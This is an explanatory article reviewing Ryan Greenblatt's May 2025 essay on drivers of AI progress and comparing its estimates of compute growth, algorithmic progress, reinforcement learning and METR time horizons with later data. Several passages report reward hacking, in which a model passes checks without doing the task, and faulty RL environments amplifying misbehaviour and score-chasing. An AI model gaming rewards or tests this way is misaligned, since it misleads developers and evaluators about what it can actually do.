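# Ryan Greenblatt's May 2025 post on AI progress trends, checked against later developments

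## What did the post say was driving AI progress?

Ryan Greenblatt's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, published on 2 May 2025, is an essay on why AI models were getting better and how long the improvement could last. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He attributed the improvement to the computing power companies use for training and the algorithms they train with, and estimated how quickly computing power was growing and algorithms were improving. He warned that he was "quite uncertain about a bunch of this", and several of his figures are guesses from public reports and rumour.

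Much of the essay depends on three models that were then new. Elon Musk's company xAI said in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) that it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. OpenAI had released GPT‑4.5, which it called its "largest and best model for chat yet" in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). In April it released o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

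Companies build such models in stages. The first, pretraining, has traditionally taken most of the compute (computing power, which researchers count in arithmetic operations). The model goes through a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers measure its predictions with a number called the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. GPT‑4.5 came mainly from a bigger pretraining run, while o3 came mainly from more RL.

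Greenblatt uses "RL environment" to mean one distinct task together with a way of checking the result. A commenter, snewman, asked whether he meant broad types of task, such as coding or maths, or the individual problems within them. Greenblatt replied that he counted each problem in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, as its own environment, even though they all share one basic set-up. A problem also has to differ enough from the others to be useful. He wrote that OpenAI could easily produce grade-school maths problems, but that one more of them would be worthless for RL.

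Scaffolding is the software around a trained model, including the tools it can call, the instructions it receives, and the loop that lets it try again. Better scaffolding can improve performance without further training.

Effective compute combines growth in compute and growth in algorithms into one number by multiplying them. If a new method needs only one unit of compute to reach a performance that used to take three, a developer who uses one unit has three units of effective compute. Greenblatt thought this number was useful but crude, because some improvements help more at larger scale, some arrive in jumps, and the recent large gains in competition maths and programming did not seem to carry over to other domains.

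### Computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had found that the training compute of notable models grew 4x to 5x a year between 2010 and May 2024. Greenblatt took 4.5x as the trend and expected growth to slow to about 3.5x a year "or possibly much lower".

Few companies seemed to be keeping up with the compute trend. Greenblatt thought Grok 3 was roughly on it, but he saw no other company that had released a model with much more compute than OpenAI's GPT‑4 of March 2023 and then kept it in service. That last condition excludes GPT‑4.5, which was also a very large run. At 4.5x a year, a model on the trend would have used about 18 times GPT‑4's compute by February 2025. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong the day before Greenblatt's post, puts both Grok 3 and GPT‑4.5 at possibly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times GPT‑4.

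Greenblatt discounted GPT‑4.5 because OpenAI was about to withdraw it. The company had announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it would switch the model off for developers on 14 July 2025, since the newer GPT‑4.1 did as well or better on many key capabilities at much lower cost. But snewman objected that the withdrawal didn't matter, because OpenAI had still chosen to do a large training run and the coming GPT‑5 might be based on it. Greenblatt replied, "Yep, good point." The objection weakens his case, because a trend in training runs should include a large run even if the company stops selling the resulting model.

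His argument from the length of training runs is stronger. Part of the 4.5x had come from companies training for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models had grown about 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and saw economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027. Greenblatt expected runs to stop getting longer, and thought they might get a bit shorter, because algorithms were improving so fast. A company that starts a long run forgoes any better methods its researchers find before the run ends.

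Dividing 4.5x by 1.4x leaves about 3.2x a year. A second analysis by Epoch AI gives a lower figure of 2.4x, because chips got faster by 1.41x a year and the number of chips per run grew by 1.69x. Gaps in the data mean that the separate growth rates in this analysis multiply to somewhat less than the total, but the lower figure still gives the caveat "possibly much lower" some basis.

He also thought that extra compute was improving pretraining less than it once had, and that this was pushing companies towards RL. RL compute is probably slower and harder to scale up, which might limit growth in total compute for a while.

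As a check, Greenblatt multiplied the growth in spending on training, about 2.6x a year, by the growth in operations per dollar, about 1.35x a year:

2.6 × 1.35 ≈ 3.5

The spending figure is the least certain. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. With operations per dollar growing at 1.35x a year, that interval implies compute growth of 2.7x to 4.2x a year. Longer runs also cost more, so the cost trend partly reflects the lengthening of runs, which Greenblatt expected to end. Nesov's estimate supports Greenblatt's number better because it compares the speed of whole training systems and excludes run length. Nesov calculated growth of 3.55x a year from GPT‑4's 2022 system to one due in 2026.

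### Algorithms

For algorithms, Greenblatt began with another Epoch AI result, a gain of about 3x a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text fell. The compute needed halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time.

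A measure of text prediction misses a good deal, and Epoch AI noted that the work covered pretraining only. Greenblatt listed improvements that lower the loss, among them better architectures, better optimisers and more efficient training code. Then he listed others that may do little for the loss and still make a model more useful:

- a better mix of pretraining data, or a training objective other than predicting one token at a time
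- longer context, meaning the amount of text a model can take in at once
- better RL, in both the algorithms and the mix of environments
- more efficient code for running the finished model
- scaffolding

Greenblatt estimated that overall algorithmic progress had been about 4.5x a year over the previous two years for the tasks he cared about, such as writing software autonomously with a generous budget for running the model. He was open to substantially higher figures. He guessed that progress on the loss alone had probably fallen to a little below 3x a year as companies focused on other things.

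Greenblatt estimated the 4.5x informally, by "eyeballing the gains from additional compute" and comparing them with the progress he took to be algorithmic. He wrote that the answer would depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. He was more confident in the weaker claim that most of the progress of the previous two years came from algorithms rather than from more training compute. He thought a new model trained with GPT‑4's compute and the methods of 2025 would not be much worse than o3.

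This differs from Epoch AI's analysis of the preceding decade, which attributed 60% to 95% of the gains in pretrained language models to compute and data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. The two claims can both be true, because Epoch AI's data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and measure text prediction, where gains from RL would hardly show. But Greenblatt bases his claim of a shift on his own judgement of a short and unusual period.

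A footnote in his essay multiplies the two rates. Epoch AI's figures, treated the same way, give a total not far from his:

| Growth per year | Epoch AI | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | 3.5x |
| Algorithms | 3x | 4.5x |
| Effective compute | 13.5x | about 16x |

Effective compute doubles every 3.2 months on Epoch AI's figures and every 3.0 months on Greenblatt's. His estimates differ from Epoch's much more on the source of progress than on its speed. Growth rates multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which raises the share from algorithms from 42% on Epoch's figures to 55% on his. His figure of 16x a year combines a forecast for compute with an estimate of recent algorithmic progress, so it describes the years ahead only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

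Greenblatt gave scaffolding the smallest role. He thought it had so far yielded "extremely minimal gains" in general-purpose autonomous software engineering. Seth Herd, another commenter, thought it unwise to estimate scaffolding's contribution to general capabilities at near zero. He pointed to the search company Perplexity, which in about two weeks had partly matched OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, Perplexity's version scored about 21% and OpenAI's about 27%. Herd credited the scaffold because two weeks leaves little time to train a model.

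Greenblatt didn't think he and Herd disagreed much. He replied that his claim was about general software engineering, and that people had beaten the baselines with scaffolding in narrower work, such as writing the low-level programs that run on AI chips. He still guessed that scaffolding would matter little in practice until AIs wrote a great deal of it themselves, since a company can get much or all of the benefit by giving a model a few general tools and doing a lot of RL. Herd acknowledged that he had missed how narrow the original claim was.

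### Why reinforcement learning was paying better

By early 2025, larger pretraining runs had reportedly disappointed. The usual explanation was that companies were running out of decent text. Greenblatt thought the public evidence supported another explanation equally well, that adding more text of reasonable quality no longer helped much. Better filtering could be part of the cause, because once a company has picked out its best data, any data it adds is worse.

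OpenAI's results for GPT‑4.5 show why he found RL more promising. On the 2024 AIME, a competition maths exam, GPT‑4.5 scored 36.7%, up from 9.3% for its predecessor GPT‑4o, but the small reasoning model o3‑mini scored 87.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, GPT‑4.5 scored 38.0%, GPT‑4o 30.7% and o3‑mini 61.0%. Pretraining still helped, though. GPT‑4.5 completed 32.6% of a set of freelance coding jobs, while o3‑mini completed 10.8%.

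Greenblatt considered the two giant models, GPT‑4.5 and Grok 3, an imperfect test. He thought OpenAI had probably not applied RL to GPT‑4.5 very effectively, because RL is awkward on a model of that size. xAI's algorithms were probably somewhat worse, and Grok 3 looked much smaller than the best size for its training budget. He inferred Grok 3's size from its speed, since GPT‑4.5 produced text about half as fast in a quick test he ran.

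The strongest evidence that RL was driving progress was the improvement from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to o3. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute for RL and still saw clear gains. Greenblatt attributed most of the improvement to this RL because he thought the pretrained model underneath o3 was probably GPT‑4.1, and that it was not much better than the GPT‑4o underneath o1. The claim that it was not much better is less certain than he made it sound, since OpenAI reported that GPT‑4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT‑4o. But those scores are for finished models, and part of the gap may come from training after pretraining.

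Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL had used about as much compute as GPT‑4's pretraining, measured in chip time. Companies by then had enough hardware to scale RL to about 30 times o3's compute. If each generation of reasoning model uses ten times the RL compute of the last, 30 times the compute is about one and a half generations beyond o3 (10^1.5 ≈ 32), a point he called "o4.5".

Greenblatt expected each tenfold increase in RL compute to bring a roughly similar gain on tasks such as software engineering, for at least another two or three tenfold increases. If those guesses were right, companies would use up their spare compute before the gains from scaling RL shrank. RL compute could then grow only as fast as companies added chips, and progress might slow.

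In May 2025, RL was limited more by environments than by compute. Greenblatt understood that companies had too few useful environments to spend all their compute on RL but were quickly adding more, so he expected RL to catch up with the available compute "pretty soon".

o3 may have beaten o1 partly because OpenAI had built many more environments. Greenblatt said that whether this kind of gain counts as algorithmic progress depends on how a company gets its data. He considered writing a better filter for web text, or a program that generates environments, very similar to algorithmic research. When an AI produces the environments and the main cost is running it, he would count that cost as training compute.

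Greenblatt distinguished environments built by hand by a large workforce, and data that a company buys, from both algorithms and compute. An algorithm is a small number of ideas or a modest amount of code, and it multiplies the value of whatever compute a company has. Purchased data does not have that effect, and a company accumulates it by continuing to pay, much as it accumulates chips. So if o3's environments came mostly from human labour, a shortage of labour would slow RL down, but if AIs or programs could produce environments in bulk, RL could continue. Greenblatt did not know which was the case.

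### The slowdown he expected

Greenblatt expected growth in training compute to slow in a few years, "maybe by around 2029", for lack of either money or chip factories. Nesov put the cost of the training systems behind Grok 3 and GPT‑4.5 at $4 billion to $5 billion each, and the cost of the one due in 2026 at $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, training compute grows only as fast as the price of computation falls, which is about 1.4x a year.

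Greenblatt guessed that AI chips already took up about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity. That share could double about 2.7 times before reaching 100%, after which further growth would have to wait for new factories. A commenter under Nesov's post assumed that AI chip output grows 1.65x a year. At that rate, the share would reach 100% in a little under four years, early in 2029. The same commenter thought AI's share of the most advanced production lines was only 5% to 10%, which would move the date to between late 2029 and 2031.

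AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does. Another comment under Nesov's post gives the same lag and explains why. Companies take time to learn how to use a much larger system well, so they would still be benefiting from the last expansion. Researchers could also keep finding better algorithms for a while with the compute they already had for experiments. If compute growth slowed in 2029, progress would then be clearly slower in 2031 or 2032.

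### What he left open

Greenblatt did not know whether pretraining had stopped producing gains or whether GPT‑4.5 was too small a step, with too little RL, to show one. He asked if models of that size would come into wider use, how much progress would slow once RL had caught up with the available compute, and how quickly companies could build RL environments. Reward hacking, in which a model passes the check without doing the task, might slow the building of environments.

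He also asked whether RL teaches a model anything new or only draws out abilities it already had from pretraining, in which case the gains might soon run out. Nesov described an experiment that provided some evidence for the pessimistic answer. Models got many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. A reader of Redwood Research's copy of the essay doubted the pessimistic answer, partly because RL had succeeded in AI systems before today's language models. Nesov himself cited the game-playing program AlphaZero as a case where RL did create new abilities, but added that nobody had yet publicly shown the same for language models.

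The post gives no date for the automation of AI research and doesn't extrapolate the time horizon, though people sometimes credit it with both forecasts. The time horizon is a measure by the testing organisation METR of how long a task AI models can complete. Greenblatt mentions METR's trend once, noting that it "looks surprisingly smooth" across the shift to reasoning models, and takes this as a reason to expect broad trends to continue even as the underlying methods change. He discussed time horizons and timelines in separate posts, including *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

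## How have its estimates of compute, reinforcement learning and algorithms held up?

### Training compute

Greenblatt's estimate that training compute would grow about 3.5x a year has held up worst of those in the essay. GPT‑4 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, based on Nesov's remark that 3 × 10²⁶ is about 15 times GPT‑4's compute. Growth of 3.5x a year from GPT‑4's release in March 2023 gives about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in March 2026 and 2.2 × 10²⁷ in December 2026.

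Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was far below that line. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to an account on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used much less. The 10²⁶ figure is five times GPT‑4's compute and less than a twentieth of what growth at 3.5x a year would have reached by December. A model that used the full 10²⁶ in mid-2026 would imply growth of about 1.6x a year since GPT‑4.

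*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure covers RL as well as pretraining. So the missing compute hasn't simply moved to a later stage of training. But Anthropic may be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures.

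"Most" leaves room for exceptions among the largest runs. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, were above 10²⁶, and he worked with a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. That would equal his estimate for GPT‑4.5, which came out 16 months earlier. He expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. From GPT‑4.5's release to the start of that run, the largest runs would have grown 2.3x a year. The rate will be lower when measured to the release of the finished model.

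OpenAI used less training compute for GPT‑5 than for GPT‑4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth".

So 3.5x was too high for the typical leading model, at least at Anthropic. The evidence on the largest runs is guesswork, but it also fits Greenblatt's hedge of "possibly much lower" better than his central figure. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it, so these findings don't imply that companies need less compute overall. He also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. The size of a single run has become a poor guide to how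 much compute a company uses or how good its model is.

### Pretraining

Greenblatt had asked whether the returns from pretraining were "mostly dead". Within a couple of months, he wrote in a comment under the essay that there was now more evidence, "or at least rumors", of substantial returns. His main example was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which seemed to be built on a newly pretrained model. The presumably smaller Sonnet 4 matched it on benchmarks like SWE-bench but was worse in general. He couldn't tell whether the gains came from better algorithms and data or from larger runs. By April 2026, he was expecting a large increase in the scale of pretraining.

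The losses that both companies published late in 2026 show that pretraining recovered. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released losses for the company's models since GPT‑3.5, measured on text they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

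Anthropic's curve bends similarly. The loss was 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 and stayed at 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The two companies test on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

The reason the loss began to fall so fast is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, much of the acceleration came from delayed gains, and the recent rate shouldn't last. Nesov infers from the same kind of data that new pretraining methods arrived in 2026 and were worth about 3x in effective compute. Pretraining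 was clearly still producing gains, but both explanations could be true, so Greenblatt's uncertainty about scale and algorithms remains.

Users benefit less than one would expect from the loss curves. Cotra and Denain's organisation, METR, found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

### Reinforcement learning

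The same disclosures allow a better test of Greenblatt's claim that o3 improved on o1 mostly through RL. That claim relied on the assumption that the two had similar pretrained models. The table shows pretraining loss and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
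| GPT‑4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Greenblatt was right about o3. Its loss on OpenAI's own code is almost the same as o1's, and a better base for a programming model should lower that loss. His view that RL was yielding larger gains than pretraining in that period also holds up. GPT‑4.5 beat GPT‑4o by 10 points through a much larger pretraining run, while o1 beat GPT‑4o by 15.5 points with no improvement in loss.

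He also made the bolder forecast that each tenfold increase in RL compute would bring a similar gain for another two or three tenfold increases. From o1 to o3, one such increase came with a gain of 6.5 points. OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, 27.4 points above o3. At 6.5 points per tenfold increase, matching that gain through RL alone would have taken more than four further tenfold increases, or about 16,000 times o3's RL compute. That is implausible, so better pretraining and methods must have supplied much of the gain.

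Controlled experiments support his expectation of smooth gains, but they also show the gains levelling off at a ceiling. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise with RL compute. Scores followed an S-shaped curve with three fitted parameters: the ceiling, the steepness, and the compute needed to reach half the total gain. A curve fitted to the earlier part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the later part.

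An S-curve can look like steady progress for a while. With a steepness of 1, raising compute from a tenth of the midpoint to ten times the midpoint takes a run from 9% to 91% of its eventual gain, but another factor of ten takes it only to 99%. Greenblatt's forecast can still hold if companies keep moving to new curves, and Khatri and colleagues found that larger models have higher ceilings. The steady gains would then come from the whole programme of improvement, of which RL compute is only one part.

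Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was more pessimistic about how much compute RL gains require. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, one for RL compute and one for the compute the model uses while answering. An improvement that took 100 times more compute at answering time took about 10,000 times more RL compute. This is consistent with smooth gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute, but it makes each increase an inefficient use of compute once RL is no longer a small part of training.

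Companies may not have scaled up RL as far as Greenblatt expected. He thought they had the hardware for about 30 times o3's RL compute, and that o3's RL had taken about as much chip time as GPT‑4's pretraining. If RL used chips as efficiently as pretraining, that scale-up would take 6 × 10²⁶ operations, six times the 10²⁶ limit that most 2026 Claude models stayed under. RL is less efficient, so the true number is lower, but it would fit under the limit only if RL got at most a sixth as much work out of each chip as pretraining does. Most Claude models therefore probably reached the 2026 frontier without the full scale-up.

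Capability scores have risen steadily since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Starting from o3's 147 in April 2025, that rate would give about 167 by September 2026, when GPT‑6 Astra scored 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 174, above the earlier trend.

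The straight line hides differences between companies. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed once each, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and suggested that large-scale RL might explain both speed-ups. If so, RL raised each company's rate of progress once and the new rate persisted, which would fit Greenblatt's forecast rather well. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with its research, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

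Whether o4.5-scale RL delivered what he expected therefore remains unknown, because companies do not publish how much RL compute their models use.

More is now known about where RL environments come from. Greenblatt had asked whether human labour would become the bottleneck. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments, and that the data company Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. Some start-ups now specialise in building environments, and Denain and Chris Barber interviewed people from them and from the labs for Epoch AI in January 2026. So companies buy a good deal of human work, but it is still unclear what share of their environments AIs or programs generate, or whether labour has slowed RL down.

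Reward hacking, Greenblatt's other worry about environments, has proved a real problem. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic runs thousands of environments, and that heavy training on even one with a faulty reward can amplify misbehaviour and score-chasing. He may be counting whole families of tasks, in which case his number isn't comparable with Greenblatt's count of single tasks. Kaplan also linked some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

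In September 2025, Greenblatt argued against some people's expectation that AI progress would leap once companies had good RL environments, in a post whose title begins *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He reasoned that companies had been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend already included the benefit. The steady rise of the ECI over the following year supports him, although Anthropic's late speed-up would count against him if better environments caused it.

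### Algorithms

Greenblatt's estimate that algorithms were improving by about 4.5x a year was probably somewhat low, but it was informal enough to fit a wide range of later results.

The nearest comparison comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the work behind Epoch AI's capability index. They put a model's capability *C* and its training compute *F* into a simple equation:

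*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from families of models that differ mainly in compute, then used it to find *b* for other models. The rise in *b* over time, divided by *k*, gives the rate of algorithmic progress, about 6x a year. The estimate of *k* is weak because it comes from only 12 models in Meta's Llama series. If the true *k* is larger, the same rise in *b* is equivalent to a smaller increase in compute, so the rate would be lower.

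In February 2026 Ho gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. His guess is higher partly because he tried to include training after pretraining, which most estimates largely miss. The published estimates he collected for pretraining ranged from about 1.1x to 300x.

Taken at face value, Ho's 10x and the 1.6x growth in compute worked out above multiply to 16x a year, the same total as Greenblatt's. The match is partly luck, since both numbers are rough and the 1.6x describes only one company. But if they are close to correct, Greenblatt was about right on the growth of effective compute and underestimated algorithms' share of it, which would be 83% rather than the 55% his figures imply. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains also suggests a larger share, and it supports Greenblatt's more confident claim that most progress came from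 algorithms.

Ho thinks these methods of measuring algorithmic progress mostly measure better data. He points to GPT‑2 and DeepSeek‑V3, released almost six years apart. At 10x a year, DeepSeek‑V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Greenblatt used a narrower definition that deliberately excluded purchased data and environments that people build by hand. Progress by that definition must be slower than Ho's 10x, and 4.5x could be correct or even too high.

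Ho's other explanation is that some improvements help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which he discusses, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the total gain from that and later changes exceeds 20,000x, or 2.23x a year, and two changes account for most of it. The extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it may be unreliable. Scale-dependent improvements also can't explain much of the progress of the past two years, when training runs grew little in size. Ho thinks better data explains that period more easily.

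The highest figures, from 16x to 60x a year, measure something different from the others. They track how fast the minimum training compute used to reach a given capability level has fallen. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate across capability levels is about 16x a year, and a weighted average is nearly 60x. A few unusual models can change the result enormously, and one capability level produced a rate of about 30,000x.

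This is the rate at which developers catch up with existing models, and there are good reasons for it to exceed the rate of progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its output, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, while a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy and must find out what works.

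The frontier rate is harder to measure because nobody can observe how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach today's best performance. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show why small experiments can't measure this. In the example, a method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Greenblatt was estimating progress at the frontier, so a catch-up rate of 60x doesn't refute his 4.5x.

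| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Model design and training methods, at 10²³ operations | 2.2x |
| Greenblatt, May 2025 | Frontier progress on practical tasks, excluding purchased data | 4.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores, adjusted for compute | about 6x |
| Ho, February 2026 | All training, including better data | 10x (2x to 50x) |
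| Falling minimum compute, 2023 to 2025 | Catching up with an existing capability | 16x to 60x |

### Chip supply

The slowdown that Greenblatt expected around 2029 cannot be tested yet. The supply of AI computing power has grown quickly, though more slowly than the 3.5x a year he forecast for training runs. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) calculates that the total stock has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Training runs can grow faster than the stock only by using a rising share of it.

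His guess that AI took up 15% of the world's chip-making capacity can be combined with the newer sales figures to estimate when AI would use all of it. If each chip gets 1.41x faster a year, growth of 2.5x a year in computing power requires about 1.8x as many chips each year. At that rate, 15% becomes 100% in a little over three years, around the autumn of 2028. New factories would push the date back, while larger chips would bring it forward because each one uses more of a factory's output. The date is close enough to 2029 that his forecast remains plausible, but it depends on his original guess of 15%.

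Money looks less likely to run out early than it did in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Nesov had thought a $140 billion training system in 2028 borderline plausible. Revenue on this scale makes such a system easier to finance, although the companies must also pay to serve their customers.

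### Scaffolding

In May 2025, Greenblatt thought that scaffolding had mattered little so far and that this would probably continue. By April 2026, he considered it increasingly important.

Greenblatt had allowed for this in his exchange with Seth Herd, where he said that better scaffolds were probably possible, perhaps ones that use far more compute while the model works. That approach has become more feasible. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Scaffolding's current contribution is hard to separate from the model's, since companies use RL to train models to work with general-purpose tools. Greenblatt's description of the past may well have been accurate in 2025, but his guess about the future proved wrong within a year.

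## Did AI task lengths grow as he expected?

The length of tasks that AI models can complete grew faster than Greenblatt forecast. His May essay mentioned METR's time-horizon trend only for its smoothness. He made numerical forecasts of the trend in August 2025, and by late 2026 it was nine months to a year ahead of them.

### How METR computes a time horizon

For most of its tasks, METR first pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent attempts each task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

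METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original version as:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *α* is higher for a more capable agent, and *β* is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the modeled chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. For GPT‑5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cut GPT‑5's odds of success by a little over 40%.

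A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't even on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT‑5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without background on it, so the two hours is the time a new hire or a freelancer would need, not someone who knows the project.

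### The August 2025 forecast

Earlier in 2025, Greenblatt took seriously the possibility of much faster progress, with companies scaling up RL so successfully that the 50% horizon reached 8 hours by August. Shortly before GPT‑5 came out, he no longer expected that, and his median guess for the model's horizon was 2.75 hours. The measured horizon was slightly lower.

After the release, Greenblatt forecast that AI task lengths would double about every 170 days for the next two years or so. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But he thought the 2025 speed-up might be a single jump that came with o3, so he chose a figure between the recent and older ones. At that rate, he expected task lengths to reach two weeks around the start of 2028.

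The arithmetic works if two weeks means 80 working hours. GPT‑5's 2 hours 17 minutes is 2.28 hours, and

80 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 35 ≈ 2^5.13

5.13 doublings × 170 days ≈ 872 days

Counting from 7 August 2025, 872 days ends on 27 December 2027.

He also put a harder milestone, 80% success on tasks that take a person a month, four years away. That estimate also follows from METR's figures, since going from 25 minutes to 160 working hours takes about 8.6 doublings, or almost exactly four years at 170 days each. He gave about a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by the start of 2028, which he calculated would need doublings every 96 days.

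### What METR measured

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates after expanding its test set from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. Greenblatt's figure of 170 days was close to the older estimate but is outside the new interval. Some of the change came from the choice of tasks, because the new set lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT‑4 and raised GPT‑5's by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes.

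The revision therefore also changes the starting point of his forecast. The table applies his 170-day rate to both GPT‑5 figures.

| Date | Forecast from 2 h 17 min | Forecast from 3 h 34 min | METR's estimate, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.6 hours | 5.6 hours | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 4.8 hours | 7.5 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 15.5 hours | 24 hours | no single figure; see below |

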